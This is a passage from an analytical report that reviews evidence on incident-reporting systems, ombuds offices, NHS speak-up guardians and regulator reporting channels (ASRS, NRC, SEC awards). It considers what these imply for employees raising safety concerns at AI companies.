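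The share of staff who had recently filed a report rose from 49% to 71% between the surveys, but the first survey covered the past six months and the second covered the past twelve. The response rate among medical physicists also rose, from 20% to 100%. The 361 reports cover a year that began in September 2020, although the system launched that December, according to the article. The new system plausibly improved reporting, but the study can't show by how much.

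### Anonymity, rewards and protection

Reports of medication errors can rise sharply without anonymity. In Gleeson and colleagues' review, three hospitals introduced systems that required the reporter's name, and reports rose at least fivefold at each. Another hospital chose paper forms because someone might trace an online report, and its reports rose by only a third. These hospitals differed in many other ways, and none had a control group, so the comparison does not show that requiring names helps.

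Anonymity probably matters more when a report reflects badly on a superior. In the South Australian trial, topics that often implicated line managers made up 17.9% of anonymous reports and 11.7% of named ones. At the three hospitals where only one unit received the package, nobody filed an anonymous report on paper, perhaps because staff realised they could be identified even if they left out their names.

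Soltes found that 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reporting even when they offered it, for example by urging callers to identify themselves. These companies were more likely to show signs of weak financial controls and had more violations on record. Companies with more misconduct to report may therefore be making it harder to report, although Soltes did not test whether discouraging anonymity changed how many people reported.

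Two hospitals in Gleeson and colleagues' review rewarded reporting. One gave each reporter a thank-you note and a gift card, and the other gave certificates and educational materials to the nursing unit with the most reports. Reports rose about fivefold at both, but both also introduced new forms and training, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the rewards. A prize for the most reports also encourages staff to report trivial things, since that is the easiest way to win.

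The effect of protection from retaliation is equally hard to isolate. Evans and colleagues gave nurses some protection by sending reports to someone other than their own manager, but they changed the form, the training and the feedback at the same time. Companies also can't assume that every added safeguard helps. A 2014 article in the Journal of Accountancy describes research in which some ways of running a fraud reporting programme made employees less willing to report.

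Safety reports are too rare for one AI company to settle such questions well with its own experiment, such as giving half of its teams a new anonymous form. A company that receives 3.3 reports a year, as in the earlier example, would need about 14 years to have an 80% chance of detecting that the form doubled reporting. Several companies could pool their results, or one company could count near misses and minor lapses, which are more common. Counting those would show whether staff use the form, but not whether they would use it to report an executive.

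### More reports, better reports and actual repairs

An intervention can raise the number of reports without making them more useful. Seferian and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 32% to 65% of hospital reports contained insights that could help fix the underlying causes.

The South Australian package brought in a wider range of reports. The number of reported falls doubled, but their share of all reports decreased from 36.1% to 23.8% because staff reported many more problems with documentation, clinical management and aggression. This wider range may have been more useful to the hospitals than the extra volume, since they already knew about falls. The equivalent at an AI company would be a channel that had mostly received complaints about harassment and expenses and began to receive reports of missing tests.

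The evidence is weakest on whether reports lead to fixes. Crouch and colleagues say that reports led to new training and changes in procedure, and more staff came to believe the department could learn. Neither finding shows that treatment became safer. After the change, the department recorded more errors that reached patients, which Crouch and colleagues attribute partly to staff classifying reports more accurately. They may be right, since a count of reports can rise without any change in safety. Evans and colleagues measured reports but did not test whether the wards fixed more problems.

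| Intervention | Design | Effect | Period measured | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports to hotlines | One round of tests, 250 companies | Found obstacles at 20%; 10% of inquiries went unanswered | Two weeks per inquiry | High for finding dead lines; no test of whether reporting rises |
| Short form, phone line, training, feedback and new routing together | Control group, mostly not randomised | About 60 more reports per 10,000 bed days | 40 weeks | Moderate |
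| Training to report drug side effects | 15 studies, eight randomised | More reports | Differs by study | Moderate for side effects, low for accusations |
| New electronic system with quick triage | Before and after, one district | 22% more reports per course of treatment | 12 months | Low |
| Anonymity | Comparison of uncontrolled studies | Large rises with and without it | Differs by study | Very low |
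| Gift cards or certificates | Two uncontrolled studies | About five times as many reports, alongside other changes | Differs by study | Very low |
| Feedback on one chosen problem | Small tests on three nursing units | Practical and popular; effect on safety unknown | A few months | Too early to judge |

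## Evaluations of ombuds offices and speak-up guardians

A shorter form or a quicker reply helps people who have already decided to report. The engineer who found the empty results folder may still be undecided. Someone may have saved the results elsewhere, or an older test may cover the new model, and she doesn't know how her manager would take the question. An ombuds office gives her someone to talk to before she decides.

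### How an ombuds office works

If her company has such an office, she can make an appointment with the ombuds (the usual modern word for an ombudsman), who listens without taking her side or the company's. They go through her options, which might be to ask the launch lead, write to the compliance team, use the anonymous line, or check a few more folders first. If she agrees, the ombuds might ask the launch lead about the test without naming her. Nobody opens an investigation, and she can leave without having accused anyone. Months later, the ombuds might tell the company's leaders, again without names, that people in several teams are unsure which tests the safety policy requires.

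Most US federal ombuds share three standards, according to ACUS's *The Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (2016): independence, confidentiality and impartiality. (ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, is a government body that recommends improvements to agencies' procedures.)

An informal talk with an ombuds suits an employee who isn't sure how serious her concern is. She doesn't need proof, and a lack of proof was the most common worry in the 2010 survey of federal employees. She can also talk without committing herself to anything, whereas she can't easily withdraw what she has written to a compliance team about a colleague.

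The drawback is that the company may never learn what the engineer said. ACUS tells agencies to state in all communications that the ombuds is "not a conduit for notice to the agency", so an employee who has told only the ombuds has not legally notified her employer. If the untested model later broke into somebody's network, the directors could truthfully say that they had no record of a warning. The engineer may also lose legal protection, because SB 53 protects reports of danger only if they go to certain recipients, and an ombuds is normally not one of them. ACUS wants ombuds to explain the formal routes to every visitor, so that nobody gives up a right by accident.

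Ombuds commonly make an exception to confidentiality when they see an imminent risk of serious harm. That works for a threat of violence, but an ombuds trained in mediation may not be able to tell whether a missing cyber test poses such a risk.

### What evaluators have measured

ACUS commissioned Houk, Rowe and colleagues to study federal ombuds offices, and they reported the results in *A Reappraisal* (2016). They surveyed offices across the government online, held interviews, collected the offices' documents and analysed the law. They also wrote case studies of the offices at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Energy, the Department of the Interior and the Internal Revenue Service, according to Ombuds Blog's *Administrative Conference of the United States Publishes First Draft of Federal Ombuds Study* (2016).

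ACUS concluded from this research that ombuds can spot problems that an agency doesn't know about or is ignoring, support changes in procedure, and save money by settling disputes early. Ombuds who serve an agency's own staff were more likely than those who serve the public to say they gave people a safe way to discuss unsafe or illegal behaviour.

The ombuds themselves reported most of these achievements. An ombuds knows whether a visitor was heard, but may not learn whether anyone fixed the problem, and has an interest in believing that the office works. The case studies can't correct for this because the researchers chose them to highlight promising practices. The study also didn't include agencies without an ombuds, so it can't show what an agency would have missed without one.

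Some ombuds have said the same. In a 2016 essay, Gadlin noted that agencies often presume that ombuds add value but lack rigorous evidence for it, and he warned against overclaiming. This summary of the essay comes from *Identifying, Collecting, Assessing and Communicating Information About Organizational Ombuds Value and Effectiveness* (Escalante and Rowe, 2026), a bibliography written partly with AI that includes a warning about possible errors. But Gadlin's point fits the federal study well.

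The evaluation branch of Justice Canada, the Canadian government's justice department, examined the department's own combined ombuds and conflict-resolution office and also surveyed employees. Between 2021-22 and 2022-23, the number of individual visitors rose from 282 to 316 and the number of meetings from 346 to 501. In the survey, 80% of respondents were at least slightly aware of the office, but only 15% were very aware. Managers were more likely to know of it (91%) than other employees (67%), although the service is meant to help people who are afraid of their managers and so should be better known among other employees.

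Among users, 71% were satisfied, but only 49% said the office had helped to resolve a workplace conflict. Another 41% said it made no difference, and 10% said it made things worse. The evaluators also listed changes that followed the ombuds's recommendations, including new training, a toolkit on preventing harassment and a revised process for managing talent. They did not check whether these changes reduced the problems that prompted them.

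Among survey respondents who had experienced a conflict and done nothing about it, 78% said they thought nobody would take corrective action, 67% feared for their reputation, and 61% feared reprisal. This fits the federal surveys in which people cited futility more often than fear, but the percentages in the evaluation imply that only about 20 people answered the question.

One of the evaluation's measures would be misleading at an AI company. Between 17% and 19% of clients decided not to file a formal complaint after using the conflict-resolution service, and the evaluation lists this among the benefits. It probably is one in a personal conflict between colleagues. But if a conversation with the office reassures an engineer enough that they don't report a missing test, the company avoids some paperwork but doesn't receive the warning.

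The United Nations has reviewed its ombuds offices twice. The second review, *Review of the Ombudsman and Mediation function in the United Nations system organizations* (Roscher, 2025), covered 28 organisations for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit and drew on documents, a questionnaire and interviews with 177 people. Since the first review in 2015, the number of organisations or groups of organisations with a stand-alone office had risen from seven to ten.

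Roscher compares the offices' caseload with the number of disputes that reach a tribunal to show that the offices are worth their cost. In 2023 the UN Secretariat, with 36,757 staff, had 2,014 requests for ombuds services, while the first-level tribunal received 198 cases. Such figures are not sufficient evidence that the offices reduce litigation, though Roscher considers them so. Most workplace disputes never reach a court, with or without an ombuds, and Roscher concedes that the caseloads are not entirely comparable. A better argument is the 2015 review's finding that organisations with no informal way to settle disputes received on average twice as many grievances a year. But organisations that invest in an ombuds may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain the difference.

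Only 12 of the organisations told Roscher that they assess their ombuds' performance, and most of those rely on internal methods such as staff surveys and user feedback.

Universities have many ombuds offices, but much of what these offices publish is their own annual reports. Montgomery College's *Third Annual Report* (2016) is typical. It reports that 115 employees visited in a year and sorts their concerns into categories that protect their anonymity, but readers can't follow any one concern to its outcome.

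### Why the results are hard to see

An evaluator of a hotline can pull 50 closed cases at random and check what happened, but an ombuds office can't allow that without breaking its promise of confidentiality to visitors. Ombuds also commonly keep no identifying records and destroy their notes once a case is over, so the notes can't come out in a lawsuit. Federal ombuds have less freedom to do this because laws on government records apply to them. Evaluators of ombuds offices therefore have to rely on totals and on visitors who volunteer to talk.

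Visitors who volunteer feedback may not be typical. In the Canadian office's own feedback survey for 2022-23, 100% of visitors said they would recommend it, but the office received only 14 completed visitor evaluations for its ombuds that year, out of 316 individual visitors to the combined service. In the evaluators' separate survey, 75% of users were likely to refer a colleague.

It is also hard to tell whether an ombuds office caused a change. If a company rewrites its testing rules after an ombuds mentions confusion about them, the head of safety may have been planning to do so anyway. The ombuds can't settle the question by identifying the visitors who complained.

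Confidentiality also limits what an ombuds can tell leaders, especially when there are few cases. Justice Canada found that senior managers wanted more detailed data, but that some categories had too few cases to share safely. Reports on patterns therefore work better for bullying, which 30 people may raise in a year, than for a safety concern that only one person raises. Telling the board that "a member of the evaluations team" is worried about an untested model, for example, comes close to naming that person.

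### England's speak-up guardians

Speak-up guardians in England's National Health Service (NHS) are the largest example of a role that offers confidential conversations, as an ombuds does, but adds a duty to follow up. Cardiff University's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians* describes the role as a response to failings at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, where hundreds of patients suffered from poor care in the 2000s. Sir Robert Francis, who had led the public inquiry into those failings, then reviewed how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. According to the National Guardian's Office, his 2015 report found that NHS culture did not always encourage or support these staff, and recommended local guardians led by a national office.

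Trusts appointed the first guardians quickly. In the Institute of Business Ethics' *Developing a network of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians to support workers*, the National Guardian recalls reporting after 100 days in the job that 200 trusts had recruited a guardian. By 2026 there were more than 1,500 guardians.

A nurse can go to a guardian in confidence if raising a concern with her manager has failed or she is afraid to try. The guardian is then supposed to follow up, helping her get a timely response and making sure she hears what happened, whereas an ombuds may leave the next step entirely to her. Guardians also sent case figures to the national office every quarter, and the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) gives the totals. This left a much better record than most ombuds offices do.

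| Year (April to March) | Cases | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | +73% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | +32% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | +26% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 0% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | +24% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | +28% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | +19% |
| April to September 2025 | 18,113 | 0% on the same months of 2024 |

Cases rose more than fivefold in seven years, so this channel stayed in use. Part of the rise must come from the growing number of guardians, and part may come from how they count cases. Some guardians adapted the national guidance on counting concerns, according to the independent evaluation of the role. GSL's *Turning data into intelligence*, a critique of the national figures, argues that guardians over-report some themes. It also points out that much of a guardian's work is helping people settle concerns with a line manager, and that the figures leave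 these concerns out.

The National Guardian's Office interpreted the flat figure for 2025 as continued willingness to speak up. After three years of growth at around 20% or more, it could equally be the first sign of a decline. The pause could also reflect the new records system that started in April 2025, or the news that summer that the office would close.

In those six months, 42% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, and 17% involved patient safety or quality. Only 12% were anonymous, compared with a median of 55% at NAVEX's customers. People seem willing to give a guardian their name, perhaps because they can meet the guardian first. About 3% of cases involved retaliation for speaking up, which the NHS calls "detriment". Only 5,304 people gave feedback, fewer than three for every ten cases, and 74% of them said they would speak up again.

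### One title, many jobs

Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) carried out the independent evaluation, reported in *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’*. They interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, then studied six trusts closely and held another 116 interviews, including with managers, national officials and workers who had taken a concern to a guardian.

They found that trusts had implemented the role so differently that "guardian" is best treated as an umbrella term for several jobs. National bodies had given only broad guidance, and trusts set their own pay, hours and duties. A hospital could therefore truthfully say it had a guardian whether the role was a full-time post or an extra task for someone with another job.

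The guardians said time made the most difference. Many said that a lack of it reduced their ability to respond to concerns and to learn from the data they collected. Guardians who are short of time will presumably help individuals first and put off the analysis, so warnings about patterns will suffer before individual help does. Some also found the job lonely and stressful. Jones and colleagues list five conditions for the role to work well: sufficient time and resources, an early and coherent strategy, supportive policies, frequent monitoring and a favourable organisational climate.

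The evaluation could not establish how much results improve when guardians have protected time. Jones and colleagues warn that comparing guardians' effectiveness makes little sense unless researchers account for differences between the guardians' jobs. The people they interviewed may also have viewed the scheme more favourably than their co-workers did. A later MSc study, which its author describes on the James and West website, looked at the role almost nine years after it began and again found wide differences in protected time, pay and seniority. If that is right, these differences have persisted beyond the start-up period.

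There is less evidence on access to the board. Trusts name an executive, and often a non-executive director, to lead on speaking up, which should give guardians a route to the board. But guardians have asked Mike Craissati, who chairs their network in the South East, how to approach and engage senior leaders, so naming a lead evidently doesn't guarantee that the lead takes an interest. Craissati has sometimes brought his own trust's executive lead to meet other guardians and their leads. None of this research compared guardians who had good access to the board with those who didn't.

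### More cases, less confidence

In its annual staff survey, the NHS asks separately whether staff feel safe raising concerns and whether they think their organisation would act on them. Few other channels have data on both. The National Guardian's Office reports the 2025 results.

| Type of concern | Feel safe raising it | Think the organisation would act | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% | 15.6 points |
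| Anything of concern | 61.5% | 47.6% | 13.9 points |

All four figures were lower than in 2024, and the combined score was the lowest in five years. Scores held steady at ambulance trusts and fell at every other type of trust. Registered nurses and midwives, a group of more than 200,000, lost more confidence than staff as a whole.

Guardians were thus handling nearly twice as many cases as in 2021/22, while fewer staff expected raising a concern to achieve anything. People may be turning to guardians because they have stopped trusting their managers to act, in which case the rising caseload partly reflects that distrust. The two trends may also be largely unrelated, since most NHS staff never use a guardian and years of strained budgets could lower anyone's confidence that the hospital will fix problems.

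Roughly one in seven respondents would feel safe raising a concern but doubt that it would achieve anything. This gap matters more than the trend, because more protection from retaliation won't help these respondents. A guardian can reduce fear by listening in confidence, but can't order a manager to hire more nurses. The National Guardian's Office itself warned that encouraging people to speak up and then failing to respond "can create disillusionment".

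### The end of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025, Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended that hospitals and other providers take over the National Guardian's Office's responsibilities. National activities would move to NHS England, which runs the health service, alongside its other work on staff opinion. *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard Contract* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that the government confirmed in August that the 2026/27 contract would still require guardians.

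NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, published in April 2026, set out the final arrangements, with the office to close at the end of June. From July 1, NHS England took on some of the office's activities, and providers became more accountable for their own arrangements. Providers must make sure that new guardians complete the mandatory training before they start, and must arrange psychological support for guardians once a national scheme ends in December 2026. The Dash review wanted the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to assess whether local arrangements work.

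The main argument for closure is that several national bodies were doing the same work. For that reason, the review aimed to "streamline functions relating to staff voice" (quoted in Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Making each hospital answer for its own culture also has some merit. The office was also less independent than its defenders suggest, since NHS England and the Care Quality Commission funded it and it was legally part of the Commission.

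Opponents object to the new owner, NHS England, because it manages the service that staff are complaining about and some of its employees will now give guardians confidential one-to-one support. Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that this would have a "chilling effect" on staff who want to speak up. The online petition *Protect Patient Safety and closure of the National Guardians Office* argues that the office's independence gave guardians their confidence and authority.

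The critics are right about the conflict of interest, but the effect of the closure on staff is hard to predict. A nurse deals with her local guardian, who in most cases worked for the hospital before the closure and still does, and she may never have heard of the national office. The guardian is more likely to notice the loss, because a national body outside the hospital's management can support a guardian when a chief executive presses them to drop a concern. NHS England will have to show that it would do the same.

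The closure could also make it harder to tell whether staff stop using guardians. The office's last report contains case figures only up to September 2025, less than three months after the Dash review recommended the closure. Outsiders won't be able to track use after that unless NHS England publishes comparable figures.

### How these offices weaken

An ombuds or guardian can gradually lose influence while the office keeps its name and web page. The UN review is the best source on how this happens because it covers many organisations.

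An ombuds office can fall out of use simply because the person in the job has too few hours. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, left its ombuds post vacant for a long time and then filled it temporarily with a part-time consultant. UNESCO abolished its post in 1992 and replaced it with a group of retired staff who mediate without pay and need no professional training. They handled 30 cases in 2023, while about 300 went to the ethics office, which has other work to do. Employees still had problems, but they took them to whoever seemed able to help.

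A second danger is dependence on one person. In 2023, five of the UN's 11 ombuds or mediation functions had a single ombuds. People confide in an ombuds they have met or a friend recommends, and that trust doesn't automatically pass to a successor. Destroyed notes make this worse. If three people complained about the same manager two years ago, the departing ombuds may be the only person who knew, and the successor can't look it up.

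Some rules that protect an ombuds's independence add to this problem. Roscher recommends fixed terms, of at most seven years if they can't be renewed, and a ban on working for the same organisation afterwards. An ombuds who isn't hoping for another job there has less reason to please the chief executive, but these rules also mean the organisation regularly loses the person its staff trust. Several UN bodies have trained volunteers to extend the office's reach, including nearly 200 at the World Food Programme. These networks can also lapse, and the International Labour Organization's is no longer active.

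Human resources departments can take over the ombuds role. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, set up a unit for informal conflict resolution inside human resources in 2024. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar unit with five full-time staff, more than many ombuds offices have. Roscher considers neither an acceptable substitute. Staff in the Atomic Energy Agency's unit may have to disclose what people told them if a dispute reaches a tribunal, which visitors to an ombuds want to avoid. Human resources may also have approved the decision a visitor is complaining about.

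Moving an ombuds office out of human resources helps but doesn't remove doubts about its neutrality. Justice Canada did this with its conflict-resolution service, and its ombuds reports directly to the department's most senior officials. Even so, only 67% of survey respondents agreed that the office was neutral, and some of those who didn't want to use it thought it sided with management.

Finally, the office can lose its access to senior leaders and the governing body. In 2025 the UN's refugee agency, under severe budget pressure, downgraded its ombuds post from director level. Only six heads of UN ombuds functions attend senior leadership meetings, and only five of the ten stand-alone offices present their annual report to the governing body. In the other five, the report may go no further than the chief executive, whose management it may criticise. The chief executive can dismiss the ombuds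 in every organisation reviewed, and only three organisations consult staff representatives first.

### Would an ombuds office suit an AI company?

No leading AI company is publicly known to have an ombuds office. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of companies' whistleblowing policies included an ombudsperson among the possible recipients of reports, but none of the three companies whose lists of recipients were published included one. Two of them listed an independent third party, which may just be an outside hotline firm. Anthropic provides part of what an ombuds does by letting employees ask informally whether something might breach its scaling policy.

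Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for an ombuds office at an AI company. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* comes closest. It calls for an anonymous reporting process outside management's control, and *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* repeats that request. Such a process would deliver concerns to people who can act on them. An ombuds would first help an employee work out whether she has a concern to report, so a company could sensibly have both.

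The UN's 2015 review suggested that an organisation consider a full-time ombuds at about 2,500 staff, so an AI company with 4,000 employees might have one or two. If employees brought cases at the rates seen in the UN Secretariat and the UN's funds and programmes, the ombuds would receive between about 75 and 220 a year. If 5% of these concerned AI safety, the share assumed earlier for hotline reports, the ombuds would hear between four and eleven such concerns a year, compared with about three expected through the hotline. Some would come from people who would never have used the hotline.

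Four safety concerns from four small teams at an AI company don't form a pattern that an ombuds can describe without identifying someone, so the usual summary for leaders would be nearly empty. Most of the office's value would depend on what visitors did next. The ombuds would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious problem, and the standing to ask each visitor for permission to take the concern to a director without naming them. If the visitor refused, the board would still not know about the concern.

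## Long-running reporting channels to regulators

An ombuds can't make a company run a missing test. If the company won't run it, the engineer can go to a regulator. The channels built for AI are too new to have a track record, since the EU's channel opened in November 2025 and California's first yearly report on staff disclosures is not due until 2027. But regulators of aviation, nuclear power and finance have taken reports for decades, and their figures give some idea of which channels people kept using.

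### How aviation separated reporting from enforcement

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

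The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. It promised not to punish people for most of the mistakes they reported, but the reports still went to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. Within a year the FAA had asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to collect the reports instead. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on April 15, 1976, according to NASA. The FAA still pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power over anyone's licence.

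A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs through another aircraft's altitude has several reasons to keep quiet, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) addresses most of them.

A pilot who makes a mistake may fear losing her licence. If she reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any fine or suspension, even if it learns of the mistake from another source and records a violation. FAA rules also prevent the agency from using her report as evidence against her in most cases.

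An airline employee who reports to NASA may fear that her airline will find out. NASA's analysts can phone her with questions, but they then remove her name and her employer's from the report. They send back the part of the form that identifies her, stamped with the date, so she can prove that she reported in time.

She may think the event was too minor to report, since the two aircraft never came close. In *CALLBACK*, NASA tells people to report anything they think worth reporting, "regardless of how insignificant it may have appeared". She doesn't need to prove that anyone broke a rule.

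Finally, she may doubt that anyone will read the report. NASA can't easily tell her what came of it after removing her name. But it publishes lessons from reports in *CALLBACK*, its monthly newsletter, so she and her colleagues can see that somebody reads the reports and passes the information on.

The immunity also makes ASRS unusually resistant to a loss of faith. A pilot gets her protection whether or not anyone acts on her report. If this benefit is *i*, the condition for reporting in the model of lost belief becomes

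*qB + i > c + rL*

With the earlier numbers, an *i* of 20 lowers the chance of action she needs to see before reporting from 0.3 to 0.1. If confidentiality also halves the risk of retaliation, from 0.1 to 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 20, so she reports if she sees any chance of action.

### What the aviation figures can and can't show

NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million in 50 years, an average of fewer than 4,000 a month, so people are still using this channel, and at a rate far above its long-run average.

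The growth has several possible causes besides trust. There are more flights than in 1976, online forms are easier to send than paper ones, and some airlines' own reporting schemes forward copies to NASA. A pilot may also file only because the immunity protects her licence. High volume therefore shows that people value what they get for reporting, but not necessarily that they believe reports make flying safer.

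ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes another aviation programme, in which employees of charter operators and similar companies filed 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025. ASRS averaged 11,000 a month over the same period. Monthly reports to the ACSF programme fell 30%, from 210 in January to 146 in June, which is too large a drop to be chance. ACSF, the foundation that runs the programme, mentions winter weather, holiday traffic, better training and improved safety as possible reasons, but accepts that fewer people may have been taking part. Six months of data aren't enough to tell whether the drop was seasonal or due to disuse, and ACSF would need the figures for the following January to find out.

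ASRS reports are also a self-selected sample. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake that the FAA might discover and punish, such as straying from an assigned altitude, than a hazard nobody would blame them for. If reports of one kind of error double, the error may have become more common, or pilots may have become more worried about penalties. NASA can use the reports to learn how something goes wrong, but it can't use them to measure how often that happens.

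The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that show a person isn't qualified to fly, nor does it cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. These exclusions make the scheme defensible to the public, but they leave out much of what an AI company's safety staff might report. Similar immunity could cover an engineer who accidentally gave a model access to the internet, but not an executive who knowingly skips a test. A colleague who reports the executive needs protection from her employer, which immunity from the regulator doesn't provide.

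Removing names works for hazards that many airlines share, like a confusing approach to an airport. But the empty results folder belongs to one company, and nobody could order the missing test without knowing which one. NASA couldn't order it in any case, because it can only warn the FAA. An AI version of ASRS would therefore be a poor way to stop a particular launch. It would be best at passing lessons from one company's near misses to other companies, which nobody did between United and TWA.

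The approach can work outside aviation. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for railways as an independent third party for the Federal Railroad Administration. That system depends on agreements between the regulator and individual railway companies, so workers can't rely on it if their employer hasn't joined. A scheme for AI staff could have the same weakness if companies were free to stay out.

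### Nuclear workers who report to the regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs its own reporting channel and has never handed it to a neutral agency. Workers at nuclear plants send their concerns, which the NRC calls allegations, directly to the regulator that inspects the plants and can penalise their owners.

This arrangement deterred pilots because the enforcer could punish them for the mistakes they confessed. It makes more sense for nuclear workers, who are mostly reporting on their employer and want an agency with the power to stop a dangerous practice. Federal law protects these workers from retaliation, and the NRC sends its findings in writing to those who give their names. It also has inspectors stationed at the plants who can check reports in person.

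The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. Use of the channel didn't collapse in those years, but the range doesn't show whether it rose or fell. The NRC also publishes more informative figures for each plant, with one count of allegations from all outside sources and another of those from workers, former workers, contractors and anonymous reporters.

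| Site | Whose allegations | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie, Florida | All outside sources | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 |
| South Texas Project | All outside sources | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Palisades, Michigan | All outside sources | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Vogtle's new reactors, Georgia | Workers and anonymous reporters | 28 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Most of these numbers are about as small as the three safety reports a year that an AI company with 4,000 employees might expect, and they vary far more than they would if the reports were independent of each other. Saint Lucie went from 4 allegations to 21 and then to 3. The yearly average is therefore a poor predictor of the next year's number.

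The NRC figures for Vogtle show that a steep fall in allegations can have an innocent explanation. Workers there made 28 allegations in 2022, when the two new reactors were unfinished, and 5 in 2023, when the first went into service. Thousands of construction workers, whose work tends to produce complaints, were leaving the site. Some of the remaining staff may also have become less willing to report, but we can't tell from the count whether they did.

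The NRC's practice is a useful precedent for California, whose Attorney General has to publish anonymised information about reports from AI staff. The NRC names a site even when it received only one allegation about it in a year. This carries some risk, because managers at a small site may look for the person who complained. The risk would be greater at an AI company where only a few people knew about the problem, so the Attorney General might reasonably publish company totals only once they reach a minimum size. But a statewide total would hide a company whose staff had stopped reporting.

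### When the regulator's own staff disagree

For disputes over technical judgement, the NRC's own staff can use the Differing Professional Opinions process, with its panel of three.

Michael Peck, a former senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. Geologists had identified faults near the plant that might shake it harder than its designers had assumed. Peck argued that the reactors should not run until the owner had shown they could withstand the stronger shaking. The agency's reviewers disagreed, a senior official rejected Peck's appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running.

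This dispute closely resembles the one between the engineer and the launch lead over the six-week-old test. Both sides knew about the faults but disagreed about whether the existing analysis covered them. Staff could get a review without accusing a colleague of misconduct, and people who understood earthquakes and reactors had to answer the objection in writing.

The panel may have been right, so Peck's defeat doesn't show that the process failed. But the reviewers worked for the agency whose decision Peck was challenging. Even careful reasoning from an internal panel may not convince someone who already suspects that the agency has made up its mind.

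Judging the process properly would require knowing how many opinions staff file each year, how often panels agree with them, and how the people who file them fare in later appraisals and promotions. The allegation figures don't help, because they cover only sources outside the NRC. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using government dissent channels, so a right of appeal may not be enough. A technical panel does more to assure an employee that someone competent will consider her objection than to ease her fear that her manager will hold it against her.

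### Paying people to report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers whistleblowers financial awards under the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that a person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. A large award can make up for the cost of losing a career in finance.

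Recent awards have been much smaller.

| SEC fiscal year (October to September) | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $255 million | 47 | About $5.4 million |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 | About $1.25 million |

The 2024 total was the third highest in the programme's history, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), so part of the fall is a return from an unusually high year. A few very large awards can also dominate an average. But 2025 had the lowest total since 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found signs by August that total payouts would rise slightly in the 2026 fiscal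 year, but with the lowest average award on record.

The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) links the 2025 results to slower enforcement, new priorities and a 17% cut in the SEC's headcount. The SEC can pay whistleblowers only after it has investigated, imposed sanctions and reviewed competing claims, which can take years. Awards in 2025 therefore mostly reflect tips from earlier years, and the effect of fewer investigators may not be fully visible yet.

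In the model of lost belief, an award increases *B*, the value of action to the person reporting. She collects the award only if the SEC acts, so its value to her is multiplied by her estimate of that chance. Someone who sees a 1% chance of action would need *B* to exceed 3,000 before reporting, and no award would persuade someone who sees no chance at all. A pilot's immunity doesn't depend on such an estimate. Smaller awards could discourage whistleblowers by lowering *B*, and fewer cases could discourage them further by lowering their estimate of the chance that the SEC will act.

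Another law firm, Constantine Cannon, complains in *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) that the SEC made almost no effort to promote its 2025 results. Both firms represent whistleblowers and earn more when awards are large. Still, potential reporters can't respond to successes they never hear about, and the SEC's silence may strengthen an impression that it has lost interest.

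The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. It made 47 awards that year, equal to less than half a percent of the remaining 11,000 or so tips, although the awards went to people who had reported in earlier years and one case can involve several tips.

Reading this many tips doesn't have to overwhelm an agency. At ten minutes each, about 12 people working full time could read the 10,000 reports ASRS receives each month, and the SEC receives far fewer. Investigating tips is harder, because a promising one may require months of work with bank records and lawyers. An agency that loses a sixth of its staff can therefore still read every tip while acting on fewer of them. A whistleblower can't tell whether a tip was weak or whether it was good but nobody had time to pursue it.

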